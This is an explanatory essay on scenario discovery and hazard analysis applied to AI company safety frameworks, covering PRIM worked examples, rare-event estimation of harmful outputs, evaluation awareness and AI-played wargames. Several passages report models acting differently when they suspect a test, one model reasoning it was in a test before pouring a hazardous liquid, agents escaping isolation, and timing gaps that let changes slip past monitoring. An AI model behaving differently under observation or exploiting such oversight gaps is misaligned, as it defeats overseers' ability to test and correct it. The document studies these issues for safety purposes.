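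Trees tend to make many small groups, which are hard to turn into a few clear scenarios, and a slightly different sample can produce a quite different tree. Ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel (2026) note in *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery* that PRIM remains the predominant method. They also tested a kind of tree that can split on a weighted combination of inputs, which should in theory need fewer splits, but it did not outperform PRIM or CART.

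Rule extraction is useful when a detailed model takes hours to run. In *Scenario Discovery via Rule Extraction*, Arzamasov and Böhm (2019) use a small number of runs to train a random forest, a statistical model that averages the answers of hundreds of decision trees. The forest predicts well but is hard to read as a rule, so they use it to label many new points as failures or successes, which takes little time, and then run PRIM on those points. In tests on a simulated electricity grid and 32 mathematical functions, this reduced the number of simulation runs needed by 75% on average.

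The method helps as long as the forest's errors are smaller than the errors from having so few runs in each slice. But if the original runs miss a small region of failures, the forest will probably label that region safe, and the data passed to PRIM will then include many invented successes there. A later version of the paper, *REDS* (2019), reports that the approach also improves results when an analyst has somebody else's runs but not the model that produced them. An outside reviewer could be in that position if a company shared its results but kept its model private.

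### An invented example with three inputs

The following example is made up to show how the method would apply to a safety framework, and its numbers do not describe any real company. A company has promised to withhold a dangerous model until its safeguards are ready. Three things are uncertain:

- *D*, the safeguard delay, is how many weeks the safeguards take. It can be anything from 0 to 20.
- *R*, the lead over rivals, is how many weeks pass before a rival releases an equally capable model. It can also be anything from 0 to 20.
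- *M*, the monitored share, is how much of the model's activity the company monitors. It ranges from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

Suppose the framework fails when *D* is greater than *R* and *M* is below 0.5. Once a rival had released its model, the company would give in to pressure and release its own with unfinished safeguards. If it was monitoring less than half of what the model does, it would then fail to notice serious misuse in time.

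The analyst draws 1,000 combinations, with every value equally likely and each input independent of the others. The delay exceeds the lead in half of them, and monitoring is below 0.5 in half of those, so about 250 runs fail (1,000 × ½ × ½). The numbers below are averages, so a real sample would differ slightly.

Since the analyst wrote the rule, there is no mystery about when the plan fails. In a real study the rule would be spread over many equations, and the search would have only the runs to go on. PRIM would start by comparing six slices, each containing 100 runs:

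| Slice removed | Failing runs lost | Density of the 900 runs left |
|---|---|---|
| *M* above 0.9 | 0 | 27.8% |
| *D* below 2 | 2.5 | 27.5% |
| *R* above 18 | 2.5 | 27.5% |
| *D* above 18 | 47.5 | 22.5% |
| *R* below 2 | 47.5 | 22.5% |
| *M* below 0.1 | 50 | 22.2% |

PRIM first removes the runs with the most monitoring, because none of them fail. After six such cuts, about 531 runs remain, including all 250 failures. Another cut to *M* would remove more failures than a cut to *D* or *R*, so PRIM next removes runs with short delays or long leads.

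It might arrive at the box "*D* above 10, *R* below 10, *M* below 0.5". Half of the runs meet each condition, so the box contains 125 runs (1,000 × ½ × ½ × ½). All of them fail, because a delay of more than 10 weeks is always longer than a lead of less than 10. The density is 1.0, but the coverage is 0.5 (125 of the 250 failures).

A wider box is "*D* above 5, *R* below 15, *M* below 0.5". Three-quarters of the runs meet each of the first two conditions and half meet the third, so this box contains about 281 runs (1,000 × ¾ × ¾ × ½). On a plot of delay against lead, the box is a square with sides of 15 weeks and an area of 225. The plan succeeds where the lead is at least as long as the delay, which is a triangle in one corner with two sides of 10 weeks and an area of 50. The plan fails in the other 175, so the density is 175 ÷ 225, or 0.78. This comes to about 219 failing runs, for a coverage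 of 0.875.

Neither box matches the failure region exactly, because the region's edge is the diagonal line where *D* equals *R*, and a box can have only vertical and horizontal sides. The analyst can add more boxes, but they only approximate the diagonal in steps. One box with a density of 1.0 covers half of the failures. Two smaller boxes in the gaps raise the coverage to 0.75, and four still smaller ones raise it to 0.875. That makes seven boxes, but ter Horst and colleagues cite advice to use no more than three or four, each with limits on two or three inputs.

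A better solution is to give PRIM a new input, *D* − *R*, which is the number of weeks by which the delay exceeds the lead. The description "*D* − *R* above 0, *M* below 0.5" fits all 250 failures and nothing else:

| Description | Runs | Failing runs | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *M* below 0.5 | 500 | 250 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| *D* above 5, *R* below 15, *M* below 0.5 | 281 | 219 | 0.78 | 0.875 |
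| *D* above 10, *R* below 10, *M* below 0.5 | 125 | 125 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| *D* − *R* above 0, *M* below 0.5 | 250 | 250 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The new description is also more informative because it shows that the danger of a delay depends on the company's lead. A company with a 15-week lead would still be ahead after a 10-week delay, but one with a two-week lead would fall behind after a three-week delay. The boxes wrongly suggest that a 10-week delay is dangerous in itself.

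However, someone has to think of trying *D* − *R*, unless software suggests it. Uncertain Futures, a reference guide to planning methods, lists versions of PRIM that first rotate the inputs to find such combinations. In this example, a rotation of 45 degrees would make the diagonal parallel to an axis. With twenty inputs, though, a rotation could produce a rule about a weighted sum of all twenty, which no manager could use. A person who understands the problem will often do better by suggesting a few meaningful differences or ratios.

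The description also depends on where the analyst draws the failure line. If the analyst counted every run in which the delay exceeds the lead as a failure, however good the monitoring, 500 runs would fail and *M* would disappear from the description. The description would then show when the company is likely to break its promise, but no longer when breaking it leads to harm. A company that relied only on this version might put all its effort into speed and neglect monitoring.

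### Changing the plan and running it again

Once the analyst knows where the plan fails, the company can try to repair it. The obvious repair is a rule requiring the company to monitor at least half of a dangerous model's activity. The rule would prevent every failure in the simulation, but that result depends on the 0.5 threshold, which the analyst chose for convenience. A company that monitors 51% of its model's activity is hardly safer than one that monitors 49%. A repair that works only because the simulation has a sharp threshold may not work in practice.

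Other repairs would prevent fewer failures but are more plausible. If the company began work on safeguards five weeks earlier, the plan would fail only when *D* exceeded *R* by more than five weeks. This happens in about 28% of the combinations of delay and lead, and monitoring is too low in half of those, so the number of failures would drop from 250 to about 141. Alternatively, the company could keep staff in reserve who can add 0.2 to the monitored share in an emergency. The plan would then fail only if *M* started below 0.3, leaving 150 failures. With both repairs, there would be about 84 failures.

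The analyst should test each version on the same 1,000 combinations, so that no version benefits from an easier set. The search is also worth repeating each time, because a repair can cause new failures. Suppose the engineers who start early come from the monitoring team, and their absence lowers the monitored share by 0.1. The early start on its own would then leave about 169 failures instead of 141. It would still be worthwhile, but the company would learn that it needs to hire people for the early start rather than just move them.

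This back-and-forth is the main purpose of the method. Bryant presents the search as a way for decision-makers to add hedges to a policy before the bad conditions arrive. The company could also track *D* − *R* as an early warning. We can't tell from the arithmetic whether a model like this deserves any trust when the subject is AI.

The managers set aside the odds of failure at the beginning, and they now need only a rough estimate of them to decide whether to start the safeguards early. Suppose a failure would cost 20 times as much as the early start. If the company hires enough people for it, the early start prevents about 44% of the failures (109 out of 250), so it is worth its cost if the chance of failure without it is more than about 11% (20 × 0.44 × 0.11 ≈ 1). A manager who puts that chance at 15% and one who puts it at 60% would both start early, so they don't need to settle who is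 right. A third who puts it at 5% would still object, and the managers would then have to argue about the odds, or about whether a failure would really cost only 20 times as much.

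## What simulated samples can and cannot show about AI

In the invented example, the search recovered a rule the analyst had written, but nobody can write down the rule that determines when a real company's safety framework fails. A simulation of a real company would have to rely on guesses about how its staff, its rivals and its AI models behave, so the search results could be no more accurate than those guesses.

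### Proposals to simulate AI governance

Supporters of Robust Decision Making have suggested applying it to AI governance anyway. A series of forum posts on deep uncertainty proposed an agent-based model, a simulation in which many actors follow their own rules and react to each other. The actors would be AI developers, governments, civil society groups and users. The analyst would list the conditions that none of these actors controls, the policies to compare and the results that matter. Software would then look for policies that perform well across tens of thousands of futures. The author sketched two versions, one about whether AI treats demographic groups fairly and one about existential risk, and called both rough and preliminary.

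A later, more practical proposal, from 2026, is for a founder to build an open-source model for AI policy think tanks using EMA Workbench, the software behind the energy tutorial. The founder might also set up a consultancy to adapt the model for each think tank. The think tanks would look for groups of futures in which their plans fail and prepare a response to each group. In one example, China might blockade chip exports from Taiwan, which makes many of the world's advanced chips, blockade its imports of materials, or invade. Taiwan's main chipmaker might destroy its factories, defend them, lose them intact, or send its staff home. That makes 12 combinations, without counting what other governments have done. The author had seen scenario exercises and many forecasts, but knew of nobody doing this kind of modelling for AI governance.

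Nobody appears to have published such a study of a developer's safety framework since. In August 2026, *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* still recommended Robust Decision Making as a method governments could use.

Two papers come close to scenario discovery for safety frameworks. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, simulated six rules for deciding how much weight an organisation should give to an AI system's advice. A rule that quickly falls back on a trusted alternative did best when the AI was consistently poor, and Dixon's own adaptive rule did best in the other conditions. The study compares policies across simulated conditions, but for organisations that use AI rather than those that build it. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race between countries as a set of mathematical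 games rather than sampling thousands of futures. The case for and against scenario discovery for safety frameworks therefore still depends on argument.

### Rare combinations

A framework may fail only when many things go wrong together. Suppose failure requires six conditions at once, and each holds in a fifth of its input's range. Failures then occupy 0.2⁶, or 0.000064, of the input space. A random sample of 1,000 futures has about a 94% chance of containing no failures (0.999936¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.94).

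| Conditions required | Share of the space | Chance that 1,000 runs all miss | Runs for a 95% chance of one hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04 | Almost zero | 74 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.03% | 373 |
| 4 | 0.0016 | 20% | About 1,900 |
| 5 | 0.00032 | 73% | About 9,400 |
| 6 | 0.000064 | 94% | About 47,000 |

One failing run isn't enough to describe the region, either. To get 30 failing runs on average, the analyst would need about 470,000 runs. Latin hypercube sampling barely helps, because it spreads the runs evenly over each input separately. It guarantees that 200 of the 1,000 runs fall in the bad fifth of each input's range, but not that any single run falls in the bad fifth of all six.

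The best reply is that simulations run quickly and the search need not be random. If each run takes a hundredth of a second, 47,000 runs take about eight minutes. About 330 of the climate study's 5.2 million runs would have landed in a region this small.

The analyst can also draw bad values more often and correct for it afterwards, which statisticians call importance sampling. Suppose the analyst takes half of the values for each input from its bad fifth. About one run in 64 (0.5⁶) then has all six conditions, so 1,000 runs contain about 16 failures. Each failure counts for 0.4⁶, or about 0.004, of an ordinary run, because each condition is 2.5 times as common as before. Dividing the weighted total by 1,000 gives the correct share, about 0.000064.

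This requires the analyst to know which end of each range is bad. That is obvious for monitoring but less so for a lead over rivals, which might make a company either careful or complacent. If the analyst guesses wrong about one of the six inputs, 1,000 runs would still produce about four failures, far more than random sampling finds. Rare combinations are therefore mostly a practical problem, manageable when the simulation runs quickly. The problem is much harder when every run is a ten-minute game between AI players, because 47,000 games run one after another would take about eleven months.

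### Failures that the simulation leaves out

More runs won't reveal a failure that the simulation cannot produce. In the invented example, the analyst had not included theft of the company's model, so even a million runs would have contained no thefts.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) makes a similar argument about tests of AI models. A test can prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, and testers look only for dangers they have thought of. In one set of tests, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of software flaws of a certain type. When other researchers gave the same model better tools and instructions, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them after several. An analyst who had seen only the first result might have simulated success rates from 0% to 20%, thinking the range generous, and no run would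 have included the true figure.

The 2026 proposal presents modelling as a way to prevent surprises like the founding of OpenAI. People in AI safety had been debating whether anyone could keep a powerful AI safely isolated, and the proposal describes the shock of seeing a company that seemed to promise not to try. But a simulation built before then would have included such a company only if its builder had already imagined one.

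An analyst can include the effect of a failure in a simulation without knowing its cause. For example, they can add an input called "isolation fails" without foreseeing how a model will escape. If OpenAI had simulated its research environments with that input in June 2026, the search could have found that an escape during an unmonitored test was the dangerous case. The company had already written about models getting past isolation and knew which tests it did not monitor, but it had not combined the two, and this method is good at finding such combinations.

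This covers the failure of any safeguard that the analyst can name, but not kinds of harm that nobody has considered or safeguards that nobody thought necessary. Several simulations by separate teams would probably miss less than a single simulation would. According to the 2026 proposal, if many think tanks adapt the same base model, they will tend to share its blind spots.

### Companies and governments that change the rules

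A simple simulation keeps the rules fixed while conditions vary, but AI companies change their rules when conditions change. Anthropic withdrew its 2023 promise to pause before it had to pause. An analyst who had simulated that promise as a fixed rule might have wrongly concluded that slow work on safeguards leads to long pauses. A company is most likely to drop a rule when it becomes hard to keep, so a simulation with fixed rules is least accurate for the difficult futures that the analyst most wants to understand.

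The obvious remedy is to simulate the reactions too. The invented example did this crudely, by having the company release its model with unfinished safeguards once a rival had caught up. In an agent-based model, companies could relax their safeguards when competitors do, and a government could pass a law after an accident. Game theory, which Root uses, is a way to work out each player's likely action from what that player stands to gain.

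The analyst can also treat the reaction itself as uncertain. If nobody knows how long a company would tolerate being behind a rival before rewriting its framework, the analyst could vary that time from zero to a year. The search might then find that the framework fails whenever that time runs out before the company's safeguards are ready. This would be useful to know even if nobody could measure how long the company would hold out, because the board could commit in advance to a minimum wait before any rewrite.

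This reply works for reactions that somebody can anticipate, but people may also react to the study itself. The 2026 proposal notes that AI companies could use an open-source model to predict what safety groups will do, and reach the relevant officials first. A company might also read the results and do just enough to fall outside the failing box, for example by monitoring 51% of a model's activity. An analyst who publishes the results should therefore expect to repeat the study.

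### Shares of runs and real odds

As in the energy study, the share of runs that fail depends on the ranges the analyst chose, so it is not a probability. If the analyst in the invented example had let the safeguard delay vary from 0 to 40 weeks instead of 0 to 20, the number of failures would have risen from 250 to about 375, even though the company was the same.

Drawing each input independently can mislead even more, because bad conditions often occur together, like the broken filter and the backlog of alerts. In the case with six conditions, the failing region is 0.0064% of the space. Suppose one of the conditions is an intense race between companies, and that it raises the probability of each of the other five from 20% to 60%. All six would then coincide about 1.6% of the time (0.2 × 0.6⁵), which is 243 times as often as if they were independent.

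Supporters of the method can reply that they never offered the share as a probability, and that a rough estimate of the odds is often enough, as it was for the managers deciding whether to start work on safeguards early. The analyst can also reweight the same runs for people who disagree. In the invented example, a manager who sees a 10% chance of monitoring falling below half would get a 5% chance of failure, while one who sees an 80% chance would get 40%, and both could see that their estimates differ because they disagree about monitoring.

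This reply is convincing for the analyst, but less so for people who read only the summary. A board member who sees "the plan fails in 25% of futures" will probably read 25% as the probability of failure. It would be safer to report the conditions under which the plan fails and leave out the percentage.

### What a clean test record proves

Companies also take samples when they test an AI model in simulated situations. If the model misbehaves with probability *p* in each test and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no misbehavior in *N* tests is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. This chance is 5% when *p* is about 3/*N*. A tester who sees no misbehavior in *N* tests can therefore say with 95% confidence that *p* is below about 3/*N*.

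After 3,000 tests with no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.1%, at 95% confidence. If users make a million similar requests a day, that still allows up to 1,000 failures a day. It would take about three million tests with no failures to lower the limit to one failure a day.

Tests are often less independent than they look. A tester who runs 50 situations 60 times each has run 3,000 tests. If the model's behaviour depends entirely on the situation, those tests cover only 50 independent cases, and the limit is 3/50, or 6%.

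The limit also applies only to conditions like those in the tests. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulations, Astra hardly ever attacked outside targets when the instructions explicitly prohibited using the internet. A tester who used only those instructions and saw no attacks in 500 runs would have reported a limit of 0.6%, even though the rate under the less explicit instructions was 12%.

### Predicting failures too rare to see

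When no test produces a harmful answer, testers can learn more by measuring how close each test came to producing one. An AI model can answer the same request differently each time, so a request it nearly always refuses may still get a harmful answer one time in 10,000. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance of a harmful answer the request's elicitation probability. For a specific harmful answer, they could calculate this probability from the probabilities the model gives to each successive word, without waiting for the answer to appear.

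The worst request in a large sample is usually more dangerous than the worst in a small one. Jones and colleagues found that the increase tends to follow a pattern. If *p* is the elicitation probability of the worst request, then −log *p* shrinks by roughly the same factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Number of requests | −log₁₀ *p* for the worst one | How often it gets a harmful answer |
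|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 time in a million |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 time in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | About 1 time in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | About 1 time in 60 |

The tester measures the first two rows and extrapolates the others, multiplying by two-thirds each time. In practice, Jones and colleagues fitted the pattern to the ten most dangerous requests in each test set.

They tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sample sizes they tried, forecasts were that close 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Underestimates are worse than overestimates in a safety test, and a simpler statistical method underestimated 72% of the time. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a tester who only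 counted failures and found none in 900 answers could conclude only that the failure rate is probably below 0.3%.

The forecasts covered samples up to a thousand times as large as the test set, but popular models answer billions of requests a day. The test requests also came from the same source as the later ones. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who change their approach when something fails, as real attackers do.

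Newer methods measure the small probabilities more efficiently. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five small open models 313 harmful requests. One of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests on a single try, but to 74% at least once in 10,000 tries.

To avoid so many tries, the researchers used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity to create a less safe version, collected its answers, and weighted each one by how likely the original model was to write it compared with the altered one. This let them estimate a rate of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers. The same number of answers from the original model would usually include no harmful ones. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample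 only from the original model, but devote more of the sampling to half-written answers that seem to be heading towards harm.

Both methods use the model's internal activity, which outside testers often can't see. Angell and colleagues also found that harmless-looking changes in wording could alter a request's risk by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one request can be badly wrong for a similar one. Angell and colleagues had more success predicting the risk of new requests from a whole set of estimates.

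### Models that recognise tests

All of these calculations assume that a model treats a test like real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, checked whether models can tell the difference. They showed 12 models 746 records, some of tests and some of real conversations, and asked which were which. They scored each model by how often it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. In each of the three commercial families, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model tested did best. Newer models have come out since, and they can probably tell the difference at least as well.

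A model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider the possibility unprompted, and if it does, it may not say so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found signals in the internal activity of six open models that distinguished tests from ordinary conversations. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no verbal sign that it suspected a test, and the internal signal barely predicted which answers would contain one. Reading a model's reasoning is therefore a poor way to rule out that it noticed the test.

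A model's frequent mentions of being tested can cause problems for evaluators. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator who declined to assess a leading model's alignment for this reason. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models.

The evidence is mixed on whether recognising a test changes how models behave. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They could then adjust its internal activity to make it behave during a test as it did with real users. The experiment shows that models can behave differently when they recognise a test, but not that this is common. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one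 study in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which doing so had at most small effects on the answers of open models.

Simulated robot tasks gave a similarly unclear result. In *SayDo* (2026), the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous tasks when it suspected a test and 39% when it did not. The suspicion may not have caused the difference, since a blatantly dangerous task is both easier to recognise as a test and easier to refuse. In one task that involved pouring a liquid, the model wrote that it was probably in a simulated test and that the right answer might be to refuse. It then decided that it was probably expected to pour the liquid, and did so.

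That case also shows that simulated samples can make a model look better or worse than it is. A model might behave better because it suspects someone is watching, or worse because it thinks nothing is real. In September 2026, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

If a model misbehaves only when it believes it is in real use, and it recognises 90% of tests, then only 300 of 3,000 clean tests are evidence of how it behaves in real use. The upper limit on its misbehaviour rate is therefore 1% instead of 0.1%. If it recognises every test, a clean record provides no evidence about real use.

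Testers can respond by building tests from real conversations, for example by removing the last reply and having the new model write another. This probably helps, but Li and colleagues found that the original model's style still affected how test-like a conversation seemed, even after they replaced the last nine messages. A developer has many of its own models' conversations to use, but an outside tester may not have access to them.

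### Games between AI players

Having AI models play the people in a tabletop exercise would add the reactions that simple simulations lack and allow far more runs than human players could manage.

*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026), a report from George Mason University, describes a single game from November 2025. Fifteen military representatives from NATO countries faced a crisis over a drilling platform near Svalbard, with Russia played by an off-the-shelf model that the report calls ChatGPT 4.0. When Norway tried to board the platform, the AI sent armed coast guard vessels, protested at the United Nations, banned some oil exports and released staged footage. The representatives disagreed about how to respond, as a good opponent should make them do. Experts on Russia recognised the style of deniable pressure.

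But the experts also found the AI too logical. It never made a nuclear threat or took a disproportionate step out of wounded pride. Wolfe attributes this partly to the instructions, which penalised escalation, and partly to the AI's training on large amounts of reasoned text. The designers also left Russia's military intelligence service out of the instructions, so the AI may have underplayed the service's aggressive covert operations. The AI also made factual mistakes, such as offering Poland better terms for gas shipments that Russia does not send there. Newer models would probably make fewer such mistakes, but Wolfe cautions that it is inherently hard to check whether an AI opponent behaves like the real one.

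One game can't show what would happen over a thousand. But League and Dawson (2026) argue in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that repeating a game does not remove the model's bias. Suppose real executives would break a promise to pause in 60% of cases and the AI players break it in 40%. After 1,000 games, the analyst would report a rate of 40% with a margin of error of about three percentage points, but that estimate would be 20 points too low.

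League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, also found that a small change in the rules can greatly change the outcome. They had AI players act out a border crisis between two nuclear powers. When the players chose their own aims, they avoided war, even after the researchers gave one side extra nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons when the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. An earlier study had found nuclear use in 95% of its simulations. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they can't yet tell whether such results come from the models or from the design of the games. In another set of games, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever had happened before, which suggests that the AI was repeating history instead of responding to the situation.

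A company that tested its safety framework this way would face the same problem. If the company told the AI playing a rival's chief executive to maximise market share, the rival would probably release its model early, but it might wait if the AI were told to act responsibly. Even over a thousand games, the results would mostly reflect whichever instruction the company chose.

The company could partly address this by treating the instructions as another uncertain input. It could run the games with several models from different developers and several descriptions of each character, then search for the conditions under which the framework fails. If the promise to pause failed under nearly every model and description, the company would have good reason to doubt that it would hold in practice. If it failed only when the simulated chief executive cared mainly about revenue, the board could check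 whether the real chief executive's pay rewards revenue too heavily.

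## A hazard analysis of a typical AI company

A simulation can combine only the conditions that someone has thought to include. Safety engineers look for missing conditions through hazard analysis, a systematic search for system states that could lead to harm, even when no single part has broken. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) applies three hazard analysis methods to an invented AI company whose staff use AI agents to write code and run it on the company's systems.

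The researchers based the hypothetical company on Californian and European law and on public documents, mainly real developers' safety frameworks and risk reports. They gave it reasonable protections: it restricts access to its models' weights, monitors its agents, has people review the agents' code before it joins the company's shared software, and runs at least some agents in closed-off environments. The researchers then asked whether the company could still lose control, meaning that people could no longer reliably limit, check, reverse or stop the agents' changes in time to prevent serious harm.

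### Why the researchers set fault trees aside

To draw a fault tree, engineers start with the event they fear and work backwards through the failures that could cause it. Suppose a tank bursts only if its metal has weakened and its pressure gets too high. If 1% of tanks have weak metal and 2% reach that pressure, about two tanks in 10,000 will burst, provided the two problems are unrelated.

Carlucci and colleagues decided against this method because it traces harm to broken parts and needs a definite event to start from. A company could lose control of its software over many months with no broken part and no such event. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, whose software was supposed to shut off the engines when sensors in the legs detected the ground. The sensors also produced false signals as the legs unfolded. Engineers knew this could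 happen, but nobody had put it in the software's requirements. The sensors and software both worked as designed, and the software shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface.

The researchers also considered splitting a disaster into steps, estimating the probability of each and combining the estimates. Analysts can do this for some cyberattacks because they have a standard catalogue of attack steps and decades of data. For loss of control, they have no agreed list of steps and no past catastrophes to count, and tests of models' tendency to misbehave are still immature. Such estimates can be badly wrong even in an established industry. Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft battery whose maker expected a certain malfunction once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

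The objection to fault trees is partly to the probabilities assigned to them. In the early 1990s, Leveson helped certify a collision-avoidance system for airliners. Its fault tree covered human and software behaviour in detail because nobody insisted on a probability for every box. She calls it the most complete she has seen in 35 years, though she thinks newer methods would have found more. An AI company that already draws fault trees could therefore keep them and add other methods for problems that build up slowly.

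### STECA: who is in charge of each safeguard?

*Safety-driven early concept analysis and development* (Fleming, 2015), an MIT doctoral thesis, presents Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), a method for analyzing systems that exist only as a written description. The analyst looks for controllers, which are people, teams or machines that give instructions and need feedback to know whether the instructions worked. For each instruction in the description, the analyst asks who gives it, what it acts on and how the controller learns the result, then checks whether two controllers, or two goals of the same controller, could conflict.

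*Including Safety during Early Development Phases of Future Air Traffic Management Concepts* (Fleming and Leveson, 2015) applied the method to a plan for American airspace. Under the plan, air traffic controllers would have to keep aircraft apart and keep each one on its assigned path. These goals conflict when another aircraft is in the way. An earlier analysis of the plan had listed "human error" as a cause of accidents, which doesn't help anyone prevent them. Fleming and Leveson proposed that keeping aircraft apart should always come first, and that its warning should be more prominent on the screen than the warning about the assigned path.

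AI companies don't describe how they control their models in any one place, so Carlucci and colleagues compiled a description from the public documents. It has 15 controllers: five AI systems, four pieces of infrastructure and six human roles. A 21-row table lists what each controller does and what feedback it gets. The researchers found about 50 gaps. The public documents cover monitors, code review and restricted environments in detail, and most of the gaps in those areas concern whether the safeguards are fast or thorough enough. The documents contain much less about who sets the rules.

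Four important actions have no named person or team behind them:

- keeping the policy on which internal systems a model may use up to date
- assessing the risk of catastrophe from internal use, and writing the quarterly summaries that California requires
- pausing or restricting a model, or switching to a weaker but trusted one, when confidence in it drops
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator, within 15 days or, if the threat is imminent, 24 hours.

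Real companies may well have people who do these jobs, as the researchers acknowledge, but outsiders can't check. The finding about pauses is also narrow. Anthropic's policy, for example, names the two people who decide whether to go ahead with a model's development and release. The gap concerns who withdraws a model that is already in use, perhaps when neither of them is available.

The researchers found a similar gap in the documentation of four automatic safeguards, including the access controls and the list of commands an agent may run without asking. The documents describe the safeguards but not who writes and updates their rules. Code reviewers look at one change at a time, so they are unlikely to notice the combined effect of many changes. If staff grant an agent a hundred small permissions, each reasonable, the agent may end up with broad access that nobody would have approved all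 at once.

Carlucci and colleagues also report that a named safety officer can widen a model's use, by allowing temporary internal deployment before a full audit, but that nobody has the matching power to narrow it. This is the weakest of their main findings, because their own table gives the same officer the power to "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment. However, the officer has no listed source of feedback for either decision, so an officer who allowed early use of a model might not hear for days that it was going badly.

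### STPA: orders that come too late

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts with the losses a company wants to avoid. The analyst then looks for hazards, which are states of the system that would lead to a loss if outside conditions were bad enough. Next, the analyst draws the controllers and the instructions they give, works out how each instruction could be unsafe, and looks for what might cause this.

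Carlucci and colleagues listed six losses, including theft of the company's secrets and loss of human control over its software, and eight hazards. Their diagram has three controllers: an oversight team, the software engineers and the AI agent, which counts as a controller because it changes the company's code. STPA considers four ways in which an instruction can be unsafe. They look like this for the oversight team's order to stop an agent:

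| Problem with the order | Example |
|---|---|
| **Withheld** | An agent produces dangerous output, and the team lets it continue |
| **Given when it should not be** | The team stops an agent that is working normally |
| **Mistimed** | The team stops the agent after the harmful output is already out |
| **Ended too soon or applied too long** | The study lists no case. An invented one is that managers freeze an agent's permissions but lift the freeze before anyone has found the fault |

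A false alarm belongs on the list because it can make people less willing to give or obey the next order, even a justified one.

The researchers used an AI model to generate about 250 explanations for the unsafe instructions, checked them, and had the model group them into 35 types. Many would be familiar to anyone who has worked in a large organisation. For example, a manager knows the safe thing to do but would be worse off for doing it, two teams each assume that the other is watching, or staff have seen so many false alarms that they ignore a real warning.

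Two of the types explain how a correct order can arrive too late. Either the warning takes too long to reach the person in charge, or that person needs approval before acting. The study's documents give a delay of about 30 minutes between the end of an agent's session and human review. Suppose that an agent makes a damaging change ten minutes into a two-hour session, and that the company's systems put the change into use an hour later. The other times here are invented:

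| Stage | Minutes since the damaging change |
|---|---|
| The change goes into use | 60 |
| The session ends and monitoring begins | 110 |
| A person reads the alert | 140 |
| A manager approves the order to stop | 185 |

Although nobody made a mistake, the order comes about two hours after the change went into use, too late to stop the session, which has already ended. A more accurate monitor would not help, and the order would still be 80 minutes late if approval were instant. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for its most serious alerts limits how long the decision takes, but not how long the alert takes to arrive.

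The company could instead monitor agents while they work, or hold each change back until someone has checked it. Carlucci and colleagues recommend that a company slow its agents down or hold their output whenever oversight can't keep up. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on lessons from past disasters, argues more generally that designing a hazard out of a system is better than trying to control it. Holding changes back removes the hazard of late alarms, but the company gives up some of the speed that made it want the agents.

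### FRAM: safeguards that wear down

Analysts use the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) to find hazards in a system where everyone is doing their job and nothing has failed. They divide the work into activities, note how each depends on the others, and ask what would happen if several activities were at the careless end of their normal range at the same time.

Analysts normally learn about the work from the people who do it. *Participatory design of an improvement intervention* drew on interviews with clinical, management and administrative staff to study how general practices handle possible sepsis. *Using Functional Resonance Analysis Methodology to identify potential safety improvements* examined drug infusions at a veterinary hospital, particularly the compromises that staff made between speed and thoroughness. Carlucci and colleagues had no staff to interview, so they worked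 from the public documents and described four ways safeguards could wear down.

In the first, all the safeguards gradually weaken together. Staff grant exceptions to the permission rules, delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and leave the review process unchanged as the agents produce more and more code. Each decision makes sense, but all of them respond to the same pressure to save time. Suppose that three separate checks each miss 10% of harmful changes. If their misses are unrelated, one harmful change in 1,000 gets past all three (0.1³). If each check slips to missing 30%, 27 in 1,000 do (0.3³). A manager who saw only one of the checks would think that misses had tripled, although 27 times as many harmful changes were getting past all three.

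A new model can cause the same problem overnight, because the upgrade changes the company's agents while the monitoring still fits the old model.

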